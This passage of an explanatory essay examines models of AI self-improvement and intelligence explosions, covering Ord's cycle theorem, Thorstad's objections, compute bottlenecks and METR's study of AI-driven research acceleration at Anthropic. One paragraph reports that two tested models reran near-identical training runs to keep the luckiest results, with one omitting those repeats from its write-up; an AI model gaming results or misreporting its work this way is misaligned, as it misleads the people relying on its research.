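where a = 0.173 makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Spending adds researchers, the researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing lets the same spending add researchers faster. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a definite date. If a year's spending could buy the equal of the whole human community at the starting price, this takes about four and a half years. A tenth of that spending takes 11 years, and a hundredth takes a little over 21.

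Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to 10,000 brains would cost $100 million by 2025, and that spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, so he forecast only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

### Exponential and faster growth

Many recent models of self-improvement use a more general equation,

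dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>,

where A measures the machine's capability, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly capability affects the rate of progress. Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>1−r</sup> times as long as the one before, so everything depends on whether r is above 1.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Result if the first doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | Steady linear growth |
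| ½ | 1.4 times as long | Faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | Equally long | Exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | Infinity after about 30 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | Infinity after 6.8 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Infinity after 4 years, as in the simplified model |

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this equation leaves out a possibility. If dA/dt = kA log A, the growth rate rises forever, but A is finite at every date. Ord later found that Kurzweil, the best-known singularitarian, had preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec because it avoids the infinity. Kurzweil found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world, so he doubted that there would be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

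### Ord's theorem about cycles

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in steps. They train a model, use it to help design the next one, and train that. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Steps in audio feedback are usually too short to notice, but each step in AI development can take months.

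Let T<sub>n</sub> be the length of the nth cycle and ΔA<sub>n</sub> the capability it adds. Ord proves that A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if

- the sum of all the T<sub>n</sub> is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA<sub>n</sub> is infinite.

Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A can become infinite only through infinitely many cycles. These fit into a finite time only if their lengths have a finite sum. The gains must have an infinite sum, because otherwise A would never pass a finite limit.

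Large gains can't compensate for cycles that shrink too slowly. Suppose the cycles last 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year and so on. Those lengths add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, even if each cycle multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. Now suppose the nth cycle lasts 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, which is slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. The lengths add up to about 101 years and the gains have no limit, so A reaches infinity within that time.

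However, A grows far more in the first two years or so in the case without a singularity. Starting from 1, it passes 2,000 within two years, and a month later it has 620 digits. In the case with a singularity, A has only about tripled by then. Whether a growth curve ends in a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it rises in any period people care about.

### A minimum cycle of three months

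Nobody can train and test a new model in no time at all, so there must be some minimum generation time. Suppose it is three months. The simplified Solomonoff model then goes through its cycles of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months as before, reaching 16 times the original speed after 3.75 years. From then on, each doubling takes three months. Four doublings a year make

2<sup>4</sup> = 16-fold growth a year.

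| Speed compared with the start | Date with no minimum | Date with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 times | 3 years | 3 years |
| 16 times | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 32 times | 3.875 years | 4 years |
| 1,024 times | 3.996 years | 5.25 years |
| About a million times | 3.999996 years | 7.75 years |

If each cycle takes some minimum time, growth settles into an ordinary exponential, though still an extremely fast one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms now multiply the effective computing power a dollar buys by about 4.5 each year. Over two years that compounds to a factor of about 20, compared with 256 for 16-fold annual growth.

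Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar limit in a different way. He borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and defines it as the strength of a capability gain's effect on later research productivity, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. A small gain grows from one cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The growth rate can't exceed the number's natural logarithm divided by the length of the cycle, however much research effort a company adds. With a reproduction number of 2 and a three-month cycle, a small gain can grow at most 16-fold a year.

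The shortest realistic cycle time depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines would take decades, and that developing better ways to train a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But a fixed model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will soon run out of useful changes, so the fastest cycles probably can't drive growth for long by themselves.

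Ord therefore expects growth in any explosion to speed up as machines replace people and the cycles shorten, continue exponentially once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because automation that merely made research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year, even without a singularity.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

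In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) is willing to assume that machines will reach roughly human intelligence, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow explosively until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Rapid growth often stops early. For example, a 1960 model fitted a curve of Solomonoff's kind to the world's population and predicted that it would be infinite by 2026, but the population is actually a little over 8 billion.

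Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up Moore's law (the doubling of transistor counts every two years) only by spending far more on research. Thorstad thinks the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove it.

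Thorstad also criticizes the evidence for explosive growth. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the large difference between what Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* reaches infinity after 18 months because it assumes that improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter. Bostrom supports this assumption with Moore's law, which he assumes roughly constant effort sustained, but the 18-fold fall in productivity shows that the effort wasn't constant.

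Thorstad is right about Bostrom's evidence, but diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. Many economists model research with the equation

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>,

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. But if AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and A measures how efficiently it uses them, then L rises in proportion to A. As Ord shows, this turns the equation into the earlier one, with

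r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, that is, when the growing number of researchers more than makes up for the increasing difficulty.

Thorstad's own example suggests that it could. Doubling the number of transistors every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied it by about three million, and the industry needed only 18 times as much research effort to do so. If its researchers had been programs whose number doubled with every doubling of transistors, there would have been three million times as many. Taking λ as 1, these figures imply a β of about 0.2 and an r of about 1.8. But this calculation treats researchers as the only input to research, and the semiconductor industry also needed increasingly expensive factories and equipment.

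Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computation has produced only linear growth in players' Elo ratings. Ord replies that the Elo scale is itself logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Nobody has shown which scale is the right one for intelligence. The best measure for premise 5 would be how much a better model speeds up the development of its successor, which game ratings cannot show.

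### Bottlenecks in research

Thorstad's remaining objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the process becomes only ten times faster. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, applies similar arithmetic to programming. If a team spends half its time on work other than writing code, and extra code is useless without that work, writing code instantly can only double the team's output.

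The most disputed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train models with and without it to see whether it helps, and that takes chips. Suppose a company suddenly has a million times as much research labour but no extra chips. Economists often describe such cases with the formula

Y = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½C<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>,

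where Y is the speed of research, L is labour, C is computing power for experiments, and all three start at 1. The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power.

| How easily labour replaces computing power | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 5.5 times | 500,000 times |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 times | 1,000 times |
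| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 times | Just under 2 times |
| Not at all | No gain | No gain |

An intelligence explosion through software alone is plausible in the first two rows and impossible in the last two. Tom Davidson, who has modelled such explosions, thinks labour can replace a lot of computing power. Skilled researchers can choose their experiments better and run them on smaller models, and more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Erdil is more sceptical, partly because some methods show their value only in large models, which take a lot of computing power to train.

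The available data don't settle whether research labour can replace computing power. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied spending on staff and computing at four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, labour easily replaced computing power, but in another, which accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do, it hardly could. Anson Ho and Whitfill have since argued that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. One could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare their progress.

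Limits on physical infrastructure could also stop an explosion that had already begun. As Thorstad says, improving AI requires energy, materials, equipment and new factories, and these could not plausibly all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. In Burtsev's model, a shortage of infrastructure can limit the capability people can use even while research is accelerating. For example, a company might design a much better model but lack the chips to run many copies of it.

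The usual reply is that software can improve a long way on existing chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms normally bring about a threefold gain each year. If automation doubled the pace of that work, the gain would be ninefold a year without new factories. Chips and power stations would still limit the total gain, but perhaps only after several years of very fast progress. Even if a bottleneck limited research to ten times its former speed, each year could still bring the decade of progress that worries Ord.

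### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

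METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
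| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed when it began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

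Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most for runaway growth. He still finds the conclusion unsurprising, though the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

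Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace implies about the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capability depends on both training computation and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
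2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these are equally important, as in the second row of the table above, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by now may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from using internal models. This agrees with the calculation, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation assumes that labour and computing power can moderately substitute for each other. If they were as hard to substitute as in the third row, no amount of AI labour could even double the pace of algorithmic progress on a fixed supply of chips. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, its finding is evidence against the strictest bottlenecks, though weak evidence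 because Anthropic's supply of chips wasn't fixed.

Cotra adds that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's result doesn't show that it will compound. We can't tell from a single change of pace whether r is above 1, because a process that has permanently doubled its speed looks the same at first as one that will double it again. Ord warns that even steadily rising growth rates wouldn't prove that a singularity was coming. Burtsev observes that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplifying progress may at first look ordinary. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure several generations of models and the time between them.

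### Can AI do a whole research project?

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and AI systems do much worse when they have to choose the research direction. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, because the models being tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen it. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

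GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, which makes a useless method look effective. Fable 5 described some of these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted its repeats. A company that used such research would have to check every result, which would offset some of the time saved.

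Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding it. Neither matched the original, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult for them.

Other tests have produced similar results. In the two case studies reported in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents handled the engineering, but the researchers whose questions they were working on rejected both results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, though they kept improving quickly at tasks a computer can check.

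These failures don't rule out a doubled pace of research at Anthropic. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people choose the questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's internal models are also more capable than the public ones Owen and Bye tested. But as long as people have to check the work, the generation time can't fall much below the time they need to decide what to try next.

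### How soon experts expect an explosion

Informed observers still disagree widely about timelines. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, but kept 2040 as his median date for when all work will be automated.

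The speed of recent progress in mathematics was a major reason for Patel's change of mind. That progress is good evidence that AI can do difficult research, but mathematics has unusually short cycles. For example, volunteers from the Lean community checked the Riemann proof within a day. A company has to train a model to find out whether a new training method makes it better, which still takes months at the largest scale.
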